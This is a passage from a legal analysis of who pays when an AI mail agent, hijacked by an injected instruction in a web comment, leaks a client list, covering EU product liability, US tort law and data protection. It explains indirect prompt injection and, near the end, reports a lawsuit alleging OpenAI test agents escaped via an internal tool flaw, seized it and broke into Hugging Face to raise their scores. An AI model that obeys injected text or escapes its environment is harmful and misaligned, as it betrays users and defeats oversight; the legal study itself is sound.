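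Many EU states are late in writing the directive into national law. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of all 27 members by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. It found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

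A claimant can't rely on a directive directly against a private company. If a member state has missed the deadline for putting the Directive into national law, the claimant would have to use the existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows. The claimant might also have a claim against the state for the delay.

Northern Ireland must also adopt the Directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. The rest of the UK keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the 1985 rules. That Act covers "goods", and it is unclear whether these include software that a customer only downloads or uses online.

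It is hard to tell whether an agent predates the new rules because its makers keep changing it. Product Law Perspective (2026), a legal blog, notes that a later substantial modification or update can bring an older product under those rules. Where product safety law sets no test of its own, an update counts as a substantial modification only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing one or increases the risk (Article 4(18)).

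Suppose Ana's app went on sale in 2025 and could only summarise messages. If its maker releases an update in March 2027 that lets it send mail, the update probably meets both conditions, so the new rules would apply from then on. An ordinary security patch would not bring the app under the new rules. A new version of the underlying model is harder to classify, since the vendor and the app maker could both argue that they had foreseen regular upgrades. A broadly written risk assessment might therefore keep an old product under the old rules for years. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar boundary in the EU's AI Act, between expected adaptation and substantial modification, as a particular difficulty for agents.

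### Who counts as a manufacturer

Software is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or on the maker's servers, but information is not, according to recital 13. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, and courts use them to interpret the rules.) In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong health advice in a newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI vendor could argue that its model also only produces text. But Ana's clients are complaining about a command that made software send a file, not about bad advice that somebody read and followed.

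The app maker is clearly a manufacturer. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is also a manufacturer, even if another company built it, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. A business that develops an agent for its own use is one too (Article 4(10)).

The vendor in Ana's case supplies a component, which can be software or a digital service. The vendor is liable if the component is defective, the app maker built it in or agreed to its inclusion, and the component made the finished product defective (Article 8(1)). The app maker remains liable too. A vendor that sells the whole agent is the manufacturer of the finished product.

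Some apps let users connect a model of their choice. Under recital 18, an app maker does not consent to such a connection merely by making it possible, so a claim about the model would go to the model's vendor alone.

An app maker can also become responsible for a model by changing it. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then puts it on the market, counts as its manufacturer (Article 8(2)). Retraining a model downloaded from a public site could make the app maker its manufacturer. Retraining a model through the vendor's own service probably would not, because the vendor has authorised the change and keeps control.

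If the vendor is based outside the EU, as many AI vendors are, the claimant can also sue the importer or any authorised representative the vendor has in the EU.

### What makes an agent defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires (Article 7). The standard is what the public at large may expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the effects of connected products and cybersecurity requirements. A security weakness can make a product defective (Recital 32).

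The case against the app maker is fairly simple. Summarising a web page is one of the most ordinary uses of such an app, and strangers can add text to many web pages. Few people would expect an app doing this to send a client list to an unknown address without asking. A warning that AI can make mistakes would not protect the app maker, because warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe (recital 31).

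A claim over the model itself is harder because no vendor offers one that resists every injected instruction. The vendor would argue that the public can't be entitled to expect such a model, and the claimants would answer that a whole industry can fall below the legal standard. English judges applying the 1985 rules have disagreed on a similar point. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the High Court refused to consider whether the supplier could have avoided the danger. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), another High Court judge considered this question relevant in some cases. EU courts have not settled the point for AI models. A claim would be stronger if the model did much worse than its competitors, or if the vendor had promoted it for unsupervised work with private data.

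If the maker keeps control of a product after its release, as it does with a hosted agent, a court assesses the product as of the time that control ended (Article 7(2)(e)). The vendor therefore can't defend a leak in 2028 by showing that its safeguards were normal in 2026. But a later improvement does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective, so Perplexity's decision to restrict Comet's access to local files in February 2026 would be useful but insufficient evidence in a similar case.

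### The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, affects the defect test. It sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including apps, and most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. It requires secure default settings and free security updates, as *A Mapping Analysis of Requirements Between the CRA and the GDPR* (2025) sets out. Under Article 10(2)(b) of the Directive, the court presumes that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question. A browser like Comet, which came with some protections turned off, would then be much harder to defend.

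It is less clear whether the Act requires protection against injected instructions. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on the Act and security agents, calls this "a real question" and leaves it open. The Act also generally excludes services that people use only through a website, so it may cover Ana's app but not the vendor's hosted model.

The Act's reporting rules are already in force. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a weakness in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A claimant could ask the court to order disclosure of these reports, which record when a company knew about an attack.

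The AI Act regulates AI systems but gives injured people no right to compensation. Courts should still consider its safety requirements when they decide whether a product is defective, according to a question-and-answer text published by EUbusiness. The most relevant is Article 15(5), which requires "high-risk" systems to resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change what the system does. An injected instruction closely fits that description, though *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds the Article's list of vulnerabilities poorly suited to agents.

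An ordinary mail assistant is probably not high-risk, so this requirement would not help Ana's clients. It might help job applicants whose data leaked from an agent that screens candidates, because Nannini and colleagues class such agents as high-risk.

### Evidence and proof

The burden of proof stays with the claimant (Article 10(1)). Ana's clients know almost nothing about how the agent works, so the Directive helps them in two ways.

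The first is access to documents. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate (Article 9). The clients could request the log of Ana's session, the results of tests with injected instructions, and any internal discussion about asking users before sending mail. The court can take steps to protect trade secrets. The rule covers only evidence the defendant has, so clients who sue the app maker alone may not get the vendor's test results, which gives them a reason to sue both.

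German business groups dislike this change. The DIHK's *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), the German chambers of commerce's response to the draft law, objects that disclosure conflicts with basic principles of German civil procedure. It also warns that companies will need costly records to defend against speculative requests.

The second kind of help is a set of presumptions, which the defendant can try to rebut.

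| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | Possible use in Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | The app maker withholds the session log |
| The product breaches a safety requirement meant to prevent such damage | Defect | The app has insecure default settings after December 2027 |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use | Defect | The app sends out a client list when asked for a summary |
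| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | A client suffers harm that usually follows from this kind of security flaw |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | No one can explain why the model obeyed the comment |

The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. The app maker would argue that its app did not malfunction so obviously, since it produced a correct summary and sent a message, which it was built to do. The clients have a good answer, because sending the list had nothing to do with Ana's request.

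If that fails, claimants can use the last presumption in the table. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of complexity and says that claimants don't have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show that proof is too difficult. Reed Smith reports that the draft laws in Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording for this presumption, and doubts whether the Directive allows that.

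### Defences for the vendor and the app maker

A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product (Article 11(1)(e)). The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, whatever the company itself knew. Member states may drop this defence. Finland's draft law drops it, while Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and several others are keeping it, according to a survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026).

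The defence should fail for indirect prompt injection in general, because the weakness has been public knowledge since 2023. Companies may be unable to fix it completely, but the defence depends on whether they could have discovered it.

Courts drew this distinction under the 1985 rules. The *National Blood Authority* case concerned patients infected with hepatitis C through transfusions. Suppliers knew that some blood carried the virus but at first had no test for it. The High Court held that the defence did not cover a known risk, even if nobody could detect the virus in a particular bag. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken a similar view in 1995, in a case about an exploding mineral water bottle.

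A vendor could still argue that a particular attack was new. EchoLeak, for example, had to get past three protections. A court would then have to decide whether the "defect" was the general weakness or the specific route the attack took. Even if it was the specific route, outside researchers found it, which suggests that Microsoft could have found it too.

The vendor's better defence is that the app maker designed the product badly. A component maker is not liable if the product's defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to the product maker's instructions (Article 11(1)(f)). The vendor would point out that the app maker gave the agent access to the whole mailbox and let it send messages without approval. This argument is strong for a vendor that only supplied a model, weaker if the vendor's guides recommended that arrangement, and useless if the vendor designed the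 whole agent.

Manufacturers can normally also defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. They cannot use this defence when the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, within their control (Article 11(2)). A company like Microsoft, which could repair Copilot on its own servers, would seldom be able to rely on it.

### The stranger, the user and the contract

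Blaming the stranger who wrote the comment would not help the vendor or the app maker in a product liability claim, though it may work in negligence. Under Article 13(1), a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when a defect also caused the damage. Recital 55 gives almost exactly Ana's situation as its example, an outsider exploiting a product's cybersecurity weakness. The claimant still has to prove the defect.

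The injured person's own fault can reduce or eliminate the compensation (Article 13(2)). The recital's example is failing to install a security update. If Ana claimed for herself, a court could reduce her award because she was careless in the permissions she gave the app. But if her clients claimed, Ana would normally be a third party too, so her carelessness would not reduce what the manufacturer owed them.

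Neither company can use its contract to limit this liability to an injured person (Article 15), so the cap of 240 in Ana's contract would not limit a valid claim under the Directive, even one by Ana herself. If both companies are liable, they are liable jointly and severally (Article 12).

### Arguments for and against strict liability

The argument for strict liability is based on the information and control that vendors have and the affected people lack. Vendors know how their models respond to injected instructions because they test them and receive reports from researchers, and only vendors can retrain the models. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives two purposes for holding those responsible for unsafe agents liable, compensating the injured and encouraging more care in design and use. Requiring proof of carelessness serves those purposes less well when the vendor holds the evidence.

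A large vendor can also spread the cost. Suppose one injected comment causes 50,000 people compensable losses of 100 each, or 5 million in total. A vendor with 10 million paying customers could recover that by charging each of them 0.50. An app maker with 20,000 customers would have to charge each of them 250, more than the 240 Ana pays in a year.

One objection is that a vendor sells the same model to novelists and to companies that connect it to mailboxes. It can't inspect every app, and it may raise everyone's prices to pay for the riskiest ones. The defence for component makers partly answers this objection, because it moves liability to the app maker when the app's design caused the trouble. It doesn't help when the model itself is defective, but then the vendor is best placed to improve it.

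The Directive exempts open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity (Article 2(2)), which protects volunteers. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects (recital 15), so an app maker that uses a volunteer's free model has no vendor to share the liability with. It is less clear whether the exemption applies when a company gives away a model to attract customers for its paid services. A claimant would argue that this is a commercial activity, but publishing the model on an open site does not by itself make it one.

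Small firms have the most to fear from the new rules. Januschewsky, a communications professional who was about to test his first app for other users, considers the rules more important than the AI Act for small businesses that build software. The Bundesrat (2026), the upper house of Germany's parliament, also pointed to the added burden on manufacturers, especially component makers. The Directive's one concession to small software suppliers is that they can agree with the company using their component that it won't try to recover compensation from them (Article 12(2)). The injured person can still sue them, and a small developer who makes the finished app gets no such protection.

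Larger companies object too. The German industry federation BDI, in an entry in the Bundestag's Lobbyregister (2026), said the reform tilts the balance against industry and could encourage abusive claims. These are predictions by interested parties about rules that no claimant has yet used. The objection about small firms is still serious, but it gives little support to the largest AI vendors.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

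The European Commission had planned a second law to make fault-based claims easier. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have let courts presume a causal link. According to *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), the claimant would first have had to show that the defendant had broken a relevant legal duty, that its fault had probably influenced the AI's output, and that the output had caused the damage. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). The proposal covered businesses as well as individuals, so it might have helped Ana's firm even if the firm is a company.

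The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the European Parliament and the member states (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). The withdrawal was also part of the Commission's effort to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

The argument resumed after agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. In a parliamentary debate in October, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, while the centre-right opposed more regulation. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a law that also covers testing and development.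 The product liability rules don't cover those stages, because a manufacturer is exempt if it never put the product on the market or into service (Article 11(1)(a)). Ana's app was already on sale, so her firm would gain more from the withdrawn proposal, which would have made fault easier to prove, than from van Sparrentak's extension.

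## The case for making the AI vendor pay: US defect and negligence law

The US has no equivalent of the EU directive. State law governs most product liability and negligence claims, so the result can depend on where Ana sues. Unlike the directive, state law lets companies bring either claim, which helps Ana. But no general rule makes software a product, and in many states the economic loss rule limits tort claims for purely financial losses like hers.

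### Design defect and negligence

A design-defect claim is about the product. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of US product liability law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and if leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The claimant therefore has to identify such an alternative.

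California makes design defect claims easier to win. Under its Supreme Court's decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant can show either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its design caused the injury. If the claimant shows the latter, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under the first test, a jury needs no expert to see that asking an agent for a summary should not cause it to send out a client list. The vendor would argue that consumers have no settled expectations about how language models resist attacks, and California courts reserve that test for products that ordinary people understand from experience.

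Negligence depends on whether the company's conduct was reasonable. Judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A company is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Suppose a vendor sells a complete mail agent and could make it ask the user before writing to a new address. Building this step and interrupting users would cost $2 million a year. Leaving it out would be careless if it would have prevented 50 leaks a year averaging $100,000 each, a saving of $5 million, but reasonable if it would have prevented only ten, a saving of $1 million. Courts rarely have such precise figures, but lawyers on each side would argue about the same quantities.

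Showing that its rivals took the same risk would not be enough to clear the vendor of negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time.

### The better design

If the vendor sells the whole agent, the claimant can point to ordinary features the vendor could have included, such as approval before sending or a list of permitted recipients. The claimant against a vendor that sells only the model has to show that a more resistant model was feasible and would probably have prevented the leak.

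Test results could help with both. Suppose the vendor's model follows 2% of the hidden instructions in a test, while a rival's follows 0.5%, all of which the vendor's model also follows. The rival's design would have stopped three-quarters of the successful attacks, so it would more likely than not have stopped this one. If the rival's rate were 1.5%, it would have stopped only a quarter, and the claimant would lose on that evidence. Running the stranger's actual comment many times through both models would give her better evidence, if the vendor still has the old version. The vendor could reply that the rival's model is less useful. Users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in a document, such as the steps in a supplier's order form, and a model trained to distrust all outside text may refuse.

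In federal court, a claimant can't use a repair made after her injury to prove negligence or a defect, but she can use it to show that the safer design was feasible if the company disputes that. California's state courts allow such evidence in strict liability claims, under *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). In those courts, a victim of a flaw like the one in Comet might therefore prefer a design-defect claim to a negligence claim, because the jury could hear that Perplexity later restricted the browser's access to local files.

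Under the Restatement, a component supplier is liable if the component is defective, or if the supplier played a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration made that product defective. A vendor whose engineers helped design Ana's mail app would therefore be more likely to be liable than one that only sold access to a general-purpose model. The vendor might argue that it warned the app maker about injected instructions. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the California Supreme Court accepted that a supplier can sometimes meet its duty to warn users by warning its buyer, if it reasonably relies on the buyer to pass the warning on. This defence doesn't excuse a defective design, though.

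### Whether software is a product

The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property sold for use or consumption, and includes other things that are distributed and used in a similar enough way. Courts have applied this definition differently. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product after readers ate poisonous mushrooms, but suggested in passing that software might be one. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another federal appeals court held that an algorithm used to assess whether to release defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law.

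The leading decision on generative AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal court in Florida in May 2025. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app, killed himself. Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims based on defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims based on ideas or expressions within it. She also let the negligence claim continue because the companies had allegedly created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app.

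Ana's clients would fit within the ruling more easily than Garcia did, because their complaint is that the software sent a file, not that it persuaded them of anything. The judge also let Garcia proceed against Google as an alleged component maker, on the theory that it had helped integrate its model into the app. That supports a claim against an AI vendor whose model is built into someone else's product. But the ruling has limited weight. The judge assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, the decision doesn't bind other courts, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could review it.

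A claimant who can't persuade a court that an agent is a product can still argue that the vendor designed it carelessly, so the classification may not decide the outcome. For example, in 2023 a California state judge rejected product liability claims by young people who said social media platforms had addicted them, but let their negligence claims go ahead. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the first of those cases to reach a verdict.

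### Whether the stranger's wrongdoing excuses the vendor

The vendor would argue that the stranger's comment was a superseding cause, the US legal term for a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability.

The Restatements mostly favour Ana if she can prove carelessness. Under section 448 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a third party's intentional wrong or crime is a superseding cause, even if the defendant's negligence created the opportunity for it, unless the defendant should have realised that someone might take that opportunity. Under section 449, a third party's act, even a crime, does not protect the defendant if the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that make the defendant negligent.

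The *Restatement (Third)* reaches a similar result in two steps. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's misconduct. Under section 34, when an independent act also helped cause the harm, a careless defendant is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. These sections mainly concern physical harm, so a court would have to extend their reasoning to a data leak.

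Ana's claim then depends on how she describes the vendor's carelessness. If she says the vendor supplied a model for use in agents without reasonable training or testing against injected instructions, the stranger's attack is the risk she has described. Those precautions exist only to prevent such attacks, so a court that found them inadequate could hardly treat the attack as unrelated. If she complains instead that the vendor kept poor records or overstated the model's accuracy, the attack falls outside the risk created by that carelessness, and her claim will probably fail.

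Two terrorism lawsuits show where courts have drawn the line on a manufacturer's liability for someone else's attack. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against companies whose fertiliser products were used in the 1993 World Trade Center bomb. The bombers had turned safe products into a weapon, and the court held that the makers could not have been expected to foresee this. In the litigation over the attacks of 11 September 2001, by contrast, a federal judge ruled in 2003 that families could pursue a claim that Boeing had made its cockpit doors too easy to force. The doors were meant partly to keep intruders out, and hijacking was a known danger. An agent that obeys a stranger's comment is closer to the weak door, because the stranger exploits it while it is doing ordinary work for a customer, without rebuilding the model or taking it away for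 his own purpose. The Boeing ruling was only preliminary, though, and did not establish that the doors were defective.

The vendor has a better chance of winning on duty, which judges usually decide before a jury hears the case. People generally have no duty to protect strangers from crime. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers did not owe people shot with illegally obtained handguns a duty to market and distribute their guns more carefully. The vendor could argue that it likewise has no relationship with Ana's clients and can't control who writes comments on websites. But the guns worked as intended, while the agent did something that neither its maker nor its user wanted.

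State courts also disagree about whether there is a duty to protect personal data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that an employer had to take reasonable care of the staff data it stored on internet-connected computers, and that the hackers' crime did not remove this duty. In *Department of Labor v. McConnell* (2019), Georgia's Supreme Court found no such general duty after an employee mistakenly emailed the details of more than 4,000 people to about 1,000 recipients. Ana's leak resembles the Georgia case because an assistant with proper access sent a file to the wrong place. Both defendants had collected the data themselves, so a vendor that supplied only a model could argue that even the Pennsylvania ruling doesn't apply to it.

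The vendor might also argue that the particular attack was too unusual to foresee. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, counters this kind of defence by attributing the opacity of advanced AI to developers' choices. Developers often put accuracy and efficiency ahead of interpretability and predictability. The article therefore proposes that courts use clear categories that favour claimants, rather than detailed inquiries, to decide whether a developer owed a duty. Courts would still examine the facts closely when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote.

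The article is about personal injury, and its premise is disputable because no developer has yet offered an equally capable model without these problems. Ana doesn't need the premise, because indirect prompt injection is already well known and courts usually ask whether the general type of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it happened. The proposal would help her most in establishing a duty of care, but a jury would still have to decide whether the stranger's act was a superseding cause.

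Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest how a court might connect an agent's behaviour to the people behind it. The court would treat three features of the AI system as evidence about human fault: its pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety architecture for a standard of care. A graph of how people, organisations and systems affected one another would then help the court divide blame among developers, companies that adapted the model, deployers and users.

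Safety architecture is the useful part in Ana's case. A missing approval step, or weak training against outside instructions, is evidence of a choice, and the graph would show whether the vendor or the app maker made it. Pursuit of goals is a poor guide here, because a log might show the agent working methodically to find the client list and send it out even though the goal was the stranger's. None of Mukherjee and Chang's five case studies, which include a vehicle collision, a biased hiring tool and a price-fixing cartel, involves a hijacked agent. A court that used the framework would have to add the stranger to the graph and still apply the Restatement rules to decide whether his act ended the vendor's responsibility.

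### The comparison with SQL injection

Courts and regulators have dealt before with attackers who hide commands in data. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly written website builds each command by pasting a visitor's text into it, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL into a search box can make the database return its records. Security writers had described this attack, SQL injection, by 1998.

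In 2003, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought a case against the clothing company Guess. A visitor had used SQL injection in February 2002 to read customers' credit card numbers through the company's website. The FTC alleged that such attacks were well known and that Guess had failed to use the simple, cheap defences available. Guess settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to set up a security programme, which an independent professional would assess every two years.

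The FTC did not treat the visitor's wrongdoing as an excuse for Guess, and Ana could argue that the stranger's wrongdoing is no excuse in her case either. But the case is a weak precedent for her. The FTC accused Guess of deceiving customers with promises about security, so it did not have to prove negligence, and no court ruled on the allegations. Guess also ran the website, so its nearest counterpart in Ana's case is the app maker or a deploying organisation.

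Lawsuits over MOVEit, a file-transfer program, come closer to a claim against a vendor. In 2023, criminals used SQL injection to steal data from many organisations that used the program. People whose data the organisations held sued both them and the program's maker, Progress Software. In July 2025, a federal judge in Massachusetts dismissed some claims and let others continue. US security agencies have also put more of the responsibility on software makers. In March 2024, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency urged them to eliminate SQL injection flaws from their products, and noted that experts had called such flaws "unforgivable" since at least 2007.

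SQL injection and prompt injection differ mainly in how they can be fixed. A programmer can stop SQL injection by sending the database the command first, with a placeholder for the visitor's text. The database parses the command before it receives the text, so the text can't change what the command means. Language models have no equivalent of that placeholder. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers who treat prompt injection as another form of SQL injection will choose the wrong defences.

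A claimant therefore can't argue, as the FTC did against Guess, that the vendor ignored a cheap and complete fix for the model's weakness, though she can make that argument about some of the controls around the model. Software makers have long known how to restrict which files a program can open or where it can send data, and these limits work even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. The SQL comparison is thus strongest against a vendor that built the whole agent, and much weaker against one that supplied only the model. The lack of a complete fix can also count against a vendor, because a company that knows its model will sometimes follow strangers' instructions has more reason to limit what the model can do.

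### One rule for AI or several

Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation depending on how the AI is used and the type of harm, rather than one rule for all AI. They also think courts can handle many AI cases with existing law, because the usual tests concern outcomes and reasonable conduct and don't require reconstructing what happened inside the model. After a leak, a court could decide whether the vendor sold a reasonably safe agent even if no one could explain why the model followed the comment.

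Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prefers negligence as the main basis for claims against developers of general-purpose models. He considers it flexible enough for systems with so many uses, and better than the alternatives at accounting for a risky activity's benefits to other people. Product liability is a poor fit for some of what these developers do, including releasing a model openly or using it only within the company.

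Current negligence law would leave many victims of leaks without a remedy, and Ramakrishnan proposes two changes. The first would extend the developer's duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a human committing a serious wrong. The second, a malfunction rule, would let a claimant take her case to a jury without further proof of carelessness if the model's behaviour closely resembled an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety.

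Ana would have a good argument under the malfunction rule, since customers legitimately expect that asking for a summary won't send out their files. The extended duty is less certain to help her. A human assistant who knowingly gave a client list to a stranger would commit a serious wrong, but one tricked into doing so would at most be careless. The vendor would argue that its model is like the tricked assistant.

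The choice between these approaches matters less for Ana than for people injured by, say, a medical system. A mail assistant is a commercial product with an ordinary use, so Abraham and Sharkey's method could plausibly lead to either product liability or negligence. Both would require evidence about feasible precautions, unless a court adopted something like the malfunction rule.

Ramakrishnan also identifies a drawback of liability that no change in the rules would remove. Developers may investigate and disclose less if their findings can be used against them. If a vendor publishes how often its model follows injected instructions, claimants can use the figures to compare it with a rival. A vendor can avoid producing this evidence by never running the test. Ramakrishnan concludes that the government or independent experts need to check developers' safety work before harm occurs. Courts can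 reduce the problem by treating a failure to test for a well-known attack as careless in itself.

### California's AB 316 and the bills in Congress

In California, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm can't argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule comes from AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. It covers the vendor, the app maker and Ana's own firm.

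AB 316 does not make defendants automatically liable, and it expressly lets them present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A vendor therefore can't defend itself by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but it can still blame the stranger who planted the text or argue that the app maker gave the model too much access. Those are the arguments vendors are most likely to make in a case about injected text, so AB 316 will probably matter more when an agent causes harm without any outside prompting.

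Two bills in Congress would change AI developers' liability nationwide, in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let individuals and attorneys general sue developers in federal court over defective designs. It would also restrict contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish specified information about those systems.

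Neither bill is known to have become law by 5 December 2026, and both will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The AI LEAD Act would help Ana by settling whether software is a product, but it would leave open whether a stranger's comment is a superseding cause. A vendor may also try to avoid the whole claim by invoking Section 230, the federal immunity for other people's content.

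### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, filing in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack during OpenAI's own hacking tests, according to the complaint, and that they were looking for data that would improve their scores. OpenAI had run the tests without the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity.

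LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime statute by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing others to access them, without permission. It relies on AB 316 to prevent OpenAI from blaming the agents. According to the complaint, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), agents had reached the internet by 26 May through a flaw in an internal tool and seized control of that tool a month later. OpenAI allegedly took the tool offline on 5 July but resumed the tests on 7 July, days before the attack. LASST would use those dates to show that OpenAI knew of the danger. OpenAI could reply that knowing about an earlier escape is different from knowingly causing access to Hugging Face's systems. It says it learned of that access only afterwards.

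OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". It may also challenge LASST's right to sue, since Hugging Face is not a party. LASST brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires claimants to have suffered a loss of their own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient loss in some circumstances. LASST is not seeking damages, only a court order against further unauthorised access.

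California filed its own suit on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation and the surrender of profits, and that OpenAI objects to being singled out over a problem that every major lab faces. The *T.J. Hooper* decision suggests that this objection would be a weak defence to a negligence claim. No court is known to have ruled on the merits of either suit by 5 December.

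Neither plaintiff alleges that outside text hijacked the agents. OpenAI built the models, ran the agents and chose the test conditions, so no third party intervened between its conduct and the harm, and there is no separate app maker to blame. A ruling against OpenAI would therefore leave open the causation defence that a vendor would use against Ana. She also couldn't recover her 100,000 through a claim like LASST's, because private claimants can't get damages under the Unfair Competition Law.

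The courts could still clarify how far AB 316 reaches. A later claim for damages might be more relevant to leaks. The state says some of OpenAI's agents entered other organisations' systems and reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. If those employees sued, a court would have to consider whether an AI vendor owes a duty of care to people who never dealt with it but whose data its agents obtained.

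## The case for making the app maker or deploying organisation pay: data protection law

Ana's clients have no contract with the app maker or the AI vendor, and in the US they might first have to persuade a court that software is a product. They can avoid both problems in the EU and the UK, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK version let people claim compensation from organisations that mishandle their personal data. The outcome depends on who was in charge of the data and how well they protected it, which makes Ana's firm and the app maker the most likely defendants.

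### An agent's autonomy as a defence

Regulators reject the argument that a deploying organisation isn't responsible when its agent sends personal data to a stranger on its own. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, treats an agent as a means of processing data, like any other software. (Processing is almost anything an organisation does with personal data, including storing, reading and sending it.) An organisation that chooses to use an agent remains responsible for following the GDPR and for managing the new risks.

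The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) took the same position a month earlier, in January 2026. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its report on agents, it wrote that AI agency "does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility". The ICO applies this to organisations that develop, deploy or integrate agents, so this covers the app maker as well as Ana's firm.

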